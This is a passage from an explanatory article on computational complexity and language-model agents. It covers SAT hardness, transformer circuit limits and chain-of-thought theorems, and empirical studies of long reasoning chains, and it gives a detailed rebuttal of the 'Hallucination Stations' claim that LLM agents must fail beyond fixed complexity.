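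Exponential growth cannot explain these failures, because ten variables have only 1,024 possible settings and a program could check them all in well under a second. Guessing could produce part of the pattern, because a model that only guessed would also do worst at middle ratios. With ten variables, a random setting is a solution about 26 per cent of the time when there are ten clauses, but only 0.3 per cent of the time when there are 43. At very high ratios, "no solution" is almost always the correct answer.

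R1 seems to have done more than guess. The other models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. Its written reasoning also resembled a backtracking search. However, R1 made mistakes such as stopping too early or considering only 47 of 48 clauses.

Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. Their first experiment used 320 formulas with 75 variables each at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models nearly always answered that the formula had a solution, so their accuracy was close to 100 per cent at the lowest ratio and close to zero at the highest. GPT-5 gave this answer less often as the ratio rose, but the change was more gradual than the real transition and came at a higher ratio.

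To prevent models from scoring well by always giving the same answer, the researchers then used pairs of formulas. Each pair contained a formula with no solution and a copy made solvable by a small edit, such as reversing one alternative or deleting one clause. A model scored only if it judged both formulas correctly, so one that always answered "yes" would be 50 per cent accurate but score zero.

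With 25 variables, GPT-5 judged 79 per cent of pairs correctly, while models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20 per cent. GPT-5's score fell to 35 per cent with 50 variables, but this figure is less reliable because only about a fifth of its runs finished. GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT with 50 variables.

The researchers also translated the formulas into two other problems, one of which was equivalent to the museum-camera problem described earlier. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models follow stable decision rules. But a model that nearly always answers "yes" would also be consistent, even without reasoning about the clauses.

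The models named in these two studies were all released before 2026, so the results don't show how well newer models would do. The prompts also asked the models to work through the formulas in writing, whereas an agent that can run code could pass a 75-variable formula to MiniSat and get the correct answer almost immediately.

### Predicting how long a solver will take

The clause ratio is only a rough guide to difficulty, because running times vary widely between instances with the same ratio. Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, built statistical models that predict how long a solver will run. Kevin Leyton-Brown, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham later introduced the name "empirical hardness models" for predictors of this kind. A researcher can build one as follows:

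1. Collect many instances of the kind the solver will face, run the solver on each one and record the time.
2. Measure features that are quick to compute, such as the number of variables, the clause ratio, how often each variable appears in negated form and how much progress the solver makes in a very short trial run.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the logarithm of the running time from these features.
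4. Test the predictions on new instances.

An agent with several solvers can use these predictions to choose the one with the shortest predicted time. A program called SATzilla used this method to win several categories of an international solver competition in 2007.

Predictions can also help an agent decide when to restart a solver that makes random choices. Suppose half of all runs finish in one second and the rest take 1,000 seconds. Letting each run finish takes about 500 seconds on average. Restarting with new random choices after each second, until a run finishes, takes two seconds on average.

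A completeness proof, such as the one for 3-SAT, can't be used to identify the ratio of 4.3, estimate the time for a particular formula or tell which of two solvers is faster. But it applies to every possible algorithm, while an empirical hardness model is reliable only for the solver and kind of instance used to build it.

### Random instances and real tasks

Random formulas lack much of the structure found in real tasks. When engineers check chip designs and software, satisfiability solvers often succeed on formulas with millions of variables. Yet a random formula near the peak with only a thousand variables can be too hard for the same solvers, especially if it has no solution. Rintanen notes that survey propagation, a method designed for random formulas, does very poorly on more practical problems. He suggests that a difficult practical task may still resemble a random one once a solver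 has dealt with its obvious structure, but his experiments don't test this.

The clause ratio can also be misleading outside the random setting. For example, a hard formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has a ratio of 4.27. Adding 900 variables that appear in no clause lowers the ratio to 0.427 but leaves the formula exactly as hard as before.

Difficulty also depends on how the solver reasons. A formula that requires 21 pigeons to fit into 20 holes, with no two in the same hole, has only 420 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. It clearly has no solution, because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind most modern satisfiability solvers, needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of holes grows. A solver that can also reason about totals can refute them in polynomial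 time.

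## What a transformer can compute with and without written reasoning

The pigeonhole formulas are hard for one form of reasoning and easy for another, so a solver can have limits that don't come from the problem. Transformers have such limits because they go through the same number of layers for every token they produce, which probably rules out some tasks that an ordinary program can do easily. A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, but some tasks then require a lot of writing.

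### One forward pass

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, each position takes a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's list separately. A computer can process all the positions in a layer at once, but it has to compute the layers in order because each one uses the output of the one before. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token. The number of layers is the same however long the input is (32 in Llama-3.1-8B).

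*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews work that compares this structure with circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT, AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits for longer inputs can have more gates but not more depth. TC⁰ still includes many problems, such as counting, sorting and multiplying long numbers.

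A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The attention average is the most demanding operation because it sums as many as n numbers, but majority gates can count, so they can compute the sum in constant depth. The number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit also has constant depth.

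The result depends on how many bits the transformer uses for each number. A position that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 1/1,000. As the input grows, these weights shrink until a fixed number of bits cannot represent them. With constant precision, a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Unlimited precision, which no real computer has, can add a lot of power.

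### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone makes a series of swaps, each between two neighbouring cups. The task is to work out the final order.

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 3 and 4 | B C E A D |

Following the swaps in order takes one step per swap, but a parallel computer can combine them in pairs. The first two swaps move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1 and the one in 3 to 2. The last two move the cup in 3 to 4, the one in 4 to 5 and the one in 5 to 3. The computer can work out both results at once and then combine them. Cup A, for example, goes from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 4. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, eight take three and a million take 20.

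The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. NC¹ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth can solve when each gate has at most two inputs. A 1989 theorem by David Barrington implies that tracking five cups is complete for NC¹. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, and most theorists believe it is smaller, although nobody has proved this. If it is smaller, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n)-bit numbers can track five cups through every list of swaps in one forward pass. Tracking four cups is in TC⁰.

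The same reasoning applies to deciding whether two towns on a map are connected by two-way roads. Omer Reingold showed in 2005 that a program can do this using memory proportional to the logarithm of the map's size. This puts the problem in the class L, and it is also complete for L. If TC⁰ is smaller than L, a fixed-depth transformer must give the wrong answer for some maps.

If each layer could do one round of combining, a 32-layer model would have more than enough layers for a million swaps. The theory therefore doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

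### Writing down the steps

A transformer with a chain of thought runs one forward pass for each token it writes, and each pass can read all the earlier tokens. What it can compute depends on how many tokens it may write. The table assumes numbers with O(log n) bits.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| O(log n) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
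| O(n) | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a program can compute |

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the results for linear and polynomial chains. They used a simplified form of attention that averages only the best-matching positions.

Writing a logarithmic number of tokens adds little to what a transformer can compute, because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all in parallel. If the input has 1,000 tokens and each of ten written tokens can take two values, there are only 1,024 chains. The circuit keeps the one in which every token matches what the transformer would have written.

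A polynomial number of tokens cannot take a transformer beyond P, because each forward pass takes polynomial time. To show that it can solve everything in P, Merrill and Sabharwal make the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the idealised computer with a tape and a moving head. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To produce the next token, it has to find out which symbol is now under the head:

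1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position. Attention can do this by averaging the moves, since the average and the number of moves together give the sum.
2. It looks for the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step, or the original input symbol if the head is there for the first time.
4. It looks up the machine's rule for this symbol and internal state, and writes the result as the next token.

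Suppose the machine's head starts at cell 1. The machine writes 0 and moves right, writes 1 and moves right, then writes 0 and moves left. The moves add up to one step right, so the head is at cell 2. The machine was last there in its second step, when it wrote 1, so the head now reads 1. The transformer doesn't have to store the whole tape, because it can recover any cell from the written history.

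To simulate a machine that runs for a million steps, a transformer needs a chain of about a million tokens. The theorems allow chains of any length, but a real model can process only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a 256,000-token window.

An agent that runs many forward passes is therefore not bound by the limits on a single pass. This is relevant to Varin and Vishal Sikka's argument that language-model agents must fail beyond a fixed complexity. The agent is still limited by the difficulty of the problem itself. Unless P equals PSPACE, no transformer that writes only a polynomial number of tokens can correctly decide, for every STRIPS task, whether a plan exists. The same limit applies to deciding whether a player can force a win in chess on n×n boards without a draw rule, and that result doesn't depend on an unproved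 assumption.

### How many tokens a task needs

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought. They use a simplified model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information can cross any point in the text. Wherever the text is split, the model must produce the next token from the part after the split, a short summary of the part before it, and the values of a few individual tokens from that earlier part. It has to make the summary without knowing what comes after the split. The size of the summary and the number of individual tokens stay fixed as the input grows.

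One task is to decide whether a string of binary digits contains more 1s than 0s. Suppose a transformer sees only a three-bit summary of the first eight digits, followed by the remaining digits in full. Only eight summaries are possible, so among nine strings of eight digits, containing from zero to eight 1s, at least two must have the same summary. Suppose these two contain three and five 1s, and the same eight digits, five of them 1s, are added to both. The totals are now eight and ten out of 16, so only the second string has a majority of 1s. The transformer gives both strings the same answer and gets one of them wrong.

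The full proof must also handle the individual tokens that the transformer can look up. It adds the same tokens to both strings in places where the transformer will look at them instead of at the digits that differ. Tomlinson and colleagues do this for every step of the chain of thought to show that a short chain cannot reveal the difference either. The number of written tokens must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

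They prove similar bounds for two other tasks. In one, the transformer must find two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number. In the other, it must decide whether a path of one-way links leads from one node of a graph to another. Some tasks need written reasoning but less of it. For example, if each entry in a list points to another entry, following k pointers takes only about k tokens, even if the list is much longer.

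The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using inputs of up to 101 items, or graphs of up to 101 nodes, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" cases at each size. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 soon did no better than random guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the majority and number-matching tasks at the largest size, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75 per cent.

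In another test, GPT-5.2 had its internal reasoning turned off but could write its steps in the answer. Limits of 50 or 100 words reduced accuracy on the larger number-matching and graph tasks, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at a size of 101. GPT-5.2 had used more tokens than it needed when it reasoned internally, so those token counts overstate the minimum. The proofs imply that any fixed word limit will be too low for large enough tasks, but only if the amount of information that can cross a point in the text stays constant.

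### Does written reasoning help more with longer problems?

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether the limit on a single pass matters in ordinary benchmarks. A theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu inspired the study. They proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough. For the smallest model in the study, the theorem applies only to prompts whose token count has more than 10³⁴ digits. It therefore suggests a reason for failures on real prompts but cannot predict them.

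The study compared short answers with written reasoning in three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B. For most tasks, the limit was 32 tokens for short answers and 2,048 for written reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, and by zero to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual multiple-choice questions.

The gain was also larger for problems with more steps. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B on school mathematics problems.

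| Calculation steps | Short answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but accuracy on a harder set of mathematics problems followed the same pattern. The gain also remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the school problems, so the models were not just reproducing memorised answers.

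The results fit the idea that a forward pass can carry out only a few dependent steps, but written reasoning also gives the model more computation in total, which could also explain them. The experiment could not separate the two effects. The multiple-choice results are hard to interpret because the models may have seen the questions in training. On programming tasks, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B by 23 points but reduced that of Qwen-2.5-7B by 29, which the study doesn't explain.

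### Possible weights and trained weights

A theorem that a transformer can compute a function shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, the majority task is in TC⁰, and a transformer with O(log n)-bit numbers can solve it in one forward pass by using attention to average the digits. Yet GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on long strings without reasoning.

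A trained model may also fail to use a method it can use. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use its written answer to count 1s, it often refused to go step by step or jumped to a wrong total. It solved the same task almost perfectly with internal reasoning, where it probably did count them.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied a task similar to the cup example. The model has to find a series of neighbour swaps that puts a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order. Repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order gives a shortest solution, so the task takes no clever search and the main difficulty is keeping track of the row.

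Guo and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the puzzles that need ten swaps, 34 per cent of those that need 30 and fewer than 10 per cent of those that need more than 50. The models' accuracy fell below 50 per cent at between 19 and 31 swaps, a point the researchers call the deterministic horizon. In their formula for GPT-4o, the chance of error per step starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step.

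The paper attributes the decline to the transformer's architecture, but its evidence for this is weak. It calculates that attention in a model like GPT-4o could distinguish about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, while a row of 16 items has only about 2⁴⁴ possible orders. It therefore accepts that total capacity is not the limit, and suggests that attention becomes less precise as the chain grows. It describes linking this idea rigorously to its capacity bound as an open problem.

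Their other main evidence is that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length raised its accuracy on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps by only 0.9 percentage points. This shows that one training method had little effect on one small model, but it doesn't rule out that other weights would work. Tracking a row of items is in P, so some transformer can do it with a polynomial number of written steps.

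### A bound on plan length

Guo's doctoral thesis, also called *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), extends the argument to planning. It states that a transformer with L layers and lists of d numbers can reliably produce plans of at most

O(L² log d ÷ (log s + log a))

steps, where s is the number of states in the task and a is the number of actions. "Reliably" means at least two times out of three. The formula divides an estimated information budget by the number of bits needed to name the current state and the next action.

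For a 32-layer transformer with d = 4,096 and a Blocksworld task with four blocks, 73 states and 12 actions, Guo gives a limit of 89 steps. The longest plans observed had only 1.4 to 1.8 steps, and Guo acknowledges this gap of about 50 times. Five factors, such as unsuitable training data and how the model divides text into tokens, reduce the estimate to about 31 steps. Guo describes this as roughly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but it is closer to a quarter. Guo attributes the remaining factor of 17 to interactions that the analysis could not separate.

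The bound is of very little use for this task, because any four-block task has a plan of at most eight moves, far below the limit of 89. The number 89 also depends on a constant that the O-notation does not specify. With a constant of 1, the formula gives about 1,257 steps.

The derivation also has problems. Guo calls the upper bound unconditional, but its proof uses the deterministic horizon, which depends on an assumption about how errors grow from step to step. To derive the horizon, Guo divides a capacity of d × O(log n) bits by O(log d) bits per step and gives the result as O(log n). This drops a factor of d ÷ log d, which is about 340 when d is 4,096.

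The argument also requires the transformer's internal numbers to hold information about every operation in the task. In the Turing machine simulation, that information stays in the written text, and each forward pass looks up only what it needs. The thesis also claims that no amount of fine-tuning can prevent accuracy from falling beyond the horizon. This cannot follow from the architecture alone, because the simulation provides weights that work for any number of steps, as long as the transformer's internal numbers have enough bits. The theorem doesn't explain the low planning scores that were observed.

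### What memory and tools add

An agent can also keep information outside the model. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, classify agents by the kind of memory they have:

| Memory | Equivalent machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states | A voice assistant that follows a set sequence of questions |
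| A stack, where the agent can read only the latest entry | Pushdown automaton | An agent that divides a task into subtasks and returns to the main task after each one |
| Unlimited memory that it can read and change anywhere | Turing machine | A research agent that saves, rereads and edits files |

Memory can matter more than the number of agents. Ten agents, each with 100 states, have 10²⁰ joint states but still form a finite automaton. If they share an unlimited memory, they can simulate a Turing machine. The memory holds the data, and the language model only has to choose the next operation. An agent can therefore work on a task whose full history would not fit in its context window.

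The categories are less clear in practice. Koohestani and colleagues treat the language model as a component with no memory, but acknowledge that its context window is a form of memory, so the first two rows apply only if the surrounding software strictly controls what the model can read. Every real agent is also technically a finite automaton, because real computers have limited storage. This fact is of little practical use, because with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens, the text alone can take about 10^1,280,000 forms.

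A tool cannot remove a bound on the problem itself, but it can make an agent much more reliable on problems that ordinary software already solves easily. Guo and colleagues found that, on the swap puzzles that need more than 20 moves, models succeeded 76 to 94 per cent of the time with an exact solver and 17 to 42 per cent without one. The remaining failures occurred because models made mistakes when passing the puzzle to the solver or copying its answer, and smaller models did so more often.

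## The argument that language-model agents must fail beyond a fixed complexity

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use complexity theory to argue that no agent built on a language model can correctly carry out tasks beyond a fixed complexity, or check another agent's work on them. The paper attracted little notice until Wired covered it in January 2026, after which other outlets repeated its claim of a mathematical proof. The proof fails, mainly because it treats the computation needed for one token as the computation needed for a whole answer. A much narrower claim, about agents with a fixed computational budget and no tools, is correct.

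### The argument and its theorem

Varin Sikka is at Stanford University. His father, Vishal Sikka, is a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP and now runs an AI company, Vianai Systems. Their argument has five steps:

1. A language model represents each of the N tokens in its input by a list of d numbers. Attention compares every token with every other, which takes O(N²·d) operations whatever the tokens mean.
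2. The model's other work grows more slowly with N, so the complexity of the whole model is O(N²·d).
3. No program can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
4. Many tasks require more than O(N²·d) steps. Examples include listing every string of k tokens, multiplying large matrices and checking that a route through a set of cities is the shortest.
5. A language model must therefore fail at these tasks, and so must any agent that relies on one.

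Theorem 1 applies this to a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N. It states that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns. According to a corollary, for some tasks, no language model can correctly verify the results.

Sikka and Sikka use "hallucinate" unusually broadly, to cover both wrong answers and right answers that a model reaches by accident without carrying out the task properly. Vishal Sikka goes further in an NDTV Profit interview, *'Current Gen AI Is Inherently Hallucinatory'*, saying that "every response from LLM is hallucinating". Under a definition this broad, the theorem could be true of a model whose answers were all correct, so it doesn't predict how often an agent will make mistakes.

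### One token or a whole answer

Sikka and Sikka posted three versions of the paper, on 10, 11 and 15 July 2025. In the first, they give O(N²·d) as the cost of "producing one token". In the last, they give it as the cost for attention to produce "the resulting sequence", and then adopt it as the cost of the whole model. But attention produces N transformed lists of numbers, one for each input token, not the text of the answer. In the last version, they also still describe each output token as the result of its own O(N²·d) calculation. Theorem 1 and its proof are the same in the first and last versions.

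A model runs one forward pass for every token it generates, so a longer answer takes more computation. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, N² is one million. If the model generates another 10,000 tokens, the text is 11,000 tokens long, and 11,000² is 121 million. The total work on attention has grown about 121 times, even if the software reuses stored results. The theorem does not limit how many tokens the model may generate, so O(N²·d) does not limit the computation for the whole answer.

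The user hwayne raised this objection on the programming forum Lobsters, in reply to yonkeltron's post *Hallucination Stations*. hwayne compared the argument to claiming that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. According to hwayne, a model that writes enough tokens can solve any problem that a program can. The theorems on chains of thought support this for a transformer with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights.

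### Counting the operations in one pass

Sikka and Sikka also measured the computation for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and report that any 17-token prompt takes exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. In this model d is 3,072, so N²·d is 17² × 3,072 = 887,808. The measured number is about 123,000 times larger.

Most of the difference comes from the model's weights. Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.21 billion of them, and for each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. For 17 tokens, that gives 2 × 3.21 billion × 17, or about 109 billion operations, which matches the measurement. This work grows in proportion to N and exceeds the work of comparing tokens until the prompt is well over ten thousand tokens long.

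Because of this mismatch, nobody can use N²·d to decide whether a particular task is too large for a particular model, although the O-notation is still correct because it ignores constant factors. In Theorem 1, n is smaller than N, so n is at most 16 for a 17-token prompt. An n³-step task then takes at most 4,096 steps, while the model performs 109 billion operations. Even by the paper's own formula, n³ can exceed N²·d only if N is larger than d, which for this model means a prompt of more than 3,072 tokens.

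These figures show only that the number of operations doesn't prevent the model from solving the task. That doesn't mean the model can solve it, since most of its operations are multiplications by fixed weights and it may not be able to use them for the task.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Under the modern form of Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem, if a time limit t₂ grows faster than t₁ × log t₁, where t₁ is another time limit, some yes/no problem can be solved within t₂ but not within t₁. This holds for all ordinary limits, such as powers of n, on a standard Turing machine with several tapes. The logarithm allows for the extra time one program needs to simulate another. Sikka and Sikka leave out the logarithm, which doesn't affect their comparison of n² with n³.

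The theorem therefore proves that some problems take more than n² steps and at most about n³. Its proof constructs a problem on which every faster program makes a mistake, as in the earlier argument about programs K and N. It doesn't show that matrix multiplication or the travelling salesman problem is one of these problems. Showing that for a particular problem takes a separate proof, such as the reduction that shows chess on n×n boards to be EXPTIME-complete. Nobody has even proved that the travelling salesman problem takes more than polynomial time. Sikka and Sikka apply the theorem to "the ones in our examples" without giving such a proof.

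A lower bound on a problem implies that a fast program fails on some instances, but Theorem 1 predicts failure on every prompt that contains a sufficiently complex task. The paper treats matrix multiplication as cubic, so Theorem 1, taken literally, predicts that a language model must hallucinate even when multiplying two 2×2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) discusses other proofs that language models must hallucinate. It warns that theorems of this type, which construct a counterexample to every program, need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions from them.

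Even when a task exceeds the computation available to an agent, the agent can say that it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. According to Futurism, OpenAI researchers gave this reason for rejecting the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they describe asking a model for the birthday of one of the researchers and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Recalling a birthday takes almost no computation, so complexity cannot explain this error. The researchers partly blame benchmarks that penalise models for expressing uncertainty.

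### Matrices and strings

The matrix example fails by the paper's own measure. Two n×n matrices contain 2n² numbers, and each number takes at least one token, so the prompt length N is at least 2n². N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which exceeds the n³ multiplications of the schoolbook method for every n. For n = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens and N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method takes one million multiplications.

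Sikka and Sikka say that the model will fail when the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of its vocabulary, but vocabulary size doesn't affect how many steps the multiplication takes. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each matrix would also have more than 16 billion entries, too many to fit in the largest context windows they mention, which hold about a million tokens.

The figure of n³ steps also describes only one method of multiplying matrices and isn't a lower bound. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes about n^2.81 steps. The paper makes the same mistake with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. That algorithm's cubic running time doesn't show that every other method is as slow.

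Listing all strings of k tokens from a set of n takes at least nᵏ steps, because there are nᵏ strings to write. This limit comes from the length of the output, as with the plan for the binary counter, and applies to every computer. It also doesn't start at N²·d, because the model runs a new forward pass for each token of the list. With two symbols and k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings, or 10,240 symbols in total, which fit in a modern context window.

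Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to "any variant" of the task, including the question of how many strings of length k can be made from n symbols. But the answer is nᵏ, which can be computed without listing the strings. For two symbols and k = 40, it is 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776, which takes at most 39 multiplications.

### Checking that a tour is the shortest

The paper's main example of verification is the travelling salesman problem. One agent proposes a tour of 20 cities and another has to confirm that no tour is shorter. Sikka and Sikka assume that the second agent must compare the proposal with every possible tour. There are 19! ÷ 2 of these, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. At a billion tours per second, checking them all would take almost two years.

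A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 can solve a 20-city problem in less than half a second at a billion steps per second. If two partial routes start in the same city, visit the same cities in different orders and end in the same place, the program can discard the longer one, because the rest of the journey doesn't depend on the order of the earlier visits. For each set of visited cities and each final city, it keeps only the shortest route, then tries each possible next city. With 20 cities, this takes at most 2²⁰ × 20 × 20, or about 419 million, steps. Sikka and Sikka exclude heuristics, approximations and precomputed bounds, but this method uses none of them and always gives the exact answer.

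Held and Karp's method still takes exponential time and would be impractical for 60 cities. Other solvers can handle much larger instances by proving that every tour must have at least a certain length, then raising this lower bound until it equals the length of the best known tour. David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used this approach to prove that a tour of 85,900 locations, from a chip-manufacturing problem, was the shortest. They published data and a program that let others check the proof. Solvers that use this approach can still take exponential time on some instances.

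The paper also claims that verifying a task is often harder than doing it. For a shortest tour, verifying can be only trivially harder, because a program that can find a shortest tour can check a proposed one by comparing their lengths. But verifying that a tour is the shortest can be much harder than finding one that happens to be the shortest or close to it, as it was for Helsgaun's tour of Sweden.

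For many other tasks, verification is much easier. As hwayne points out, NP-complete problems are an example. Matrix multiplication, the paper's own example, also has a fast test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether C is the product of A and B:

1. Choose a column r of random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

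The answers always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, each round takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook product. After 20 rounds, a wrong matrix has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Sikka and Sikka's claim that checking a cubic task generally takes cubic time is therefore false for one of the tasks they chose.

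### Why they think reasoning models cannot escape

Sikka and Sikka consider whether models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 avoid the limit by writing a long chain of thought. They believe the models do not, and give two reasons, but present this as an intuition they plan to examine more rigorously later.

A language model produces each token with the same basic operation, and a single step of a task may need more computation than that operation provides. This is a problem when a model tries to do too much in one step, but the model can divide a large step into smaller ones, as a transformer does when it simulates a Turing machine one token at a time.

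The other reason is that models have far too small a token budget for many complex tasks. This is true for some combinations of task and budget, but the paper gives no figures for either. Suppose a model can write 100,000 tokens and uses ten for each calculation. It can then do 10,000 calculations, which is enough for the 8,000 multiplications in a schoolbook product of two 20×20 matrices, but far fewer than the 419 million steps that Held and Karp's method needs to find the shortest tour of 20 cities. Sikka and Sikka also cite research at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, whose solutions grow exponentially with the number of disks.

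### Tools, formal checks and the reaction to the paper

The paper had not been peer-reviewed when Futurism reported on it, and Sikka and Sikka had listed it as a planned submission to AAAI-26, an AI conference. Coverage still spread beyond the English-language press. In a Bulgarian report titled *Учени*, Dir.bg said there was concrete mathematical evidence that AI agents could not be fully reliable.

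Vishal Sikka was less categorical than the headlines. He told Wired that "there is no way" language models "can be reliable", but he also said that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The second remark restricts the claim to a language model working alone, while Theorem 1 explicitly includes agents. The last version of the paper contains a similar concession, absent from the first, that several language models working together can do more than one. But a program can also call one model several times, so the concession also applies to an agent that uses a single model.

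Wired also presented a reply from Harmonic, a company that checks its AI system's output with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Verifying a proof this way is often far easier than finding it. The approach counters the paper's claim that agents' work cannot generally be verified, at least where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. It doesn't guarantee that the formal statement expresses what the user wanted, or that the system will find a proof.

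According to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, Amit Zavery of ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, said that the paper's conclusions did not apply to the company's agents because they depend less on a language model. ServiceNow says the agents also draw on 20 years of experience and records of 80 billion workflows. The number of records is not evidence of reliability, but an argument about a language model alone does not apply to ordinary software that carries out fixed steps.

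An opinion article in the Financial Express argues that tools only move the limit, because the language model must still decide when to use them. A model that doesn't recognise a hard problem may answer it without calling a solver. Guo and colleagues found that models with access to an exact solver still made mistakes when passing puzzles to it. But the time hierarchy theorem doesn't show that recognising when to call a tool is computationally hard. A developer can also remove the decision by sending every routing problem to a solver automatically.

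The article's main example is an agent that reviews thousands of contracts until it meets one too complex for it. Such an agent may well make errors, but nobody has defined contract review as a formal problem and proved a lower bound for it. Only tests on contracts can show how often the agent fails.

### What a fixed budget rules out

A language model that has no tools and can process only a fixed number of tokens can do only a limited amount of computation. For Llama-3.2-3B with a full context window of about 128,000 tokens, the maximum is a few quadrillion operations. The model cannot complete any task that requires more, however well it is trained. For example, it cannot list every string of 60 binary digits, because there are more than 10¹⁸ of them. To show that another task exceeds this limit, researchers need a proof of the minimum computation it requires, and no useful proof exists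 for most practical tasks.

The corollary on verification can also be stated correctly. No agent limited to a polynomial number of steps can correctly check every claim that White can force a win in chess on n×n boards without a draw rule, because that problem is EXPTIME-complete. For claims that a travelling-salesman tour is the shortest, the same conclusion holds only if P differs from NP.

Users can sometimes avoid this difficulty by asking for a tour within a given length, which is easy to check, instead of the shortest tour.

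## Tower of Hanoi and plans that are long but easy

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes an exponentially long plan, like the one for the binary counter, but each move is easy to work out. The shortest travelling salesman tour, by contrast, can be hard to find but is short to write down. Researchers use the Tower of Hanoi to test how long a language model can follow a simple procedure without a mistake. In 2025 the puzzle was at the centre of a dispute over whether such models can reason.

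### The rules and the solution

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to get them onto the third. The player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

A recursive method solves the puzzle:

1. Use the same method to move the top n − 1 disks to the second peg.
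2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
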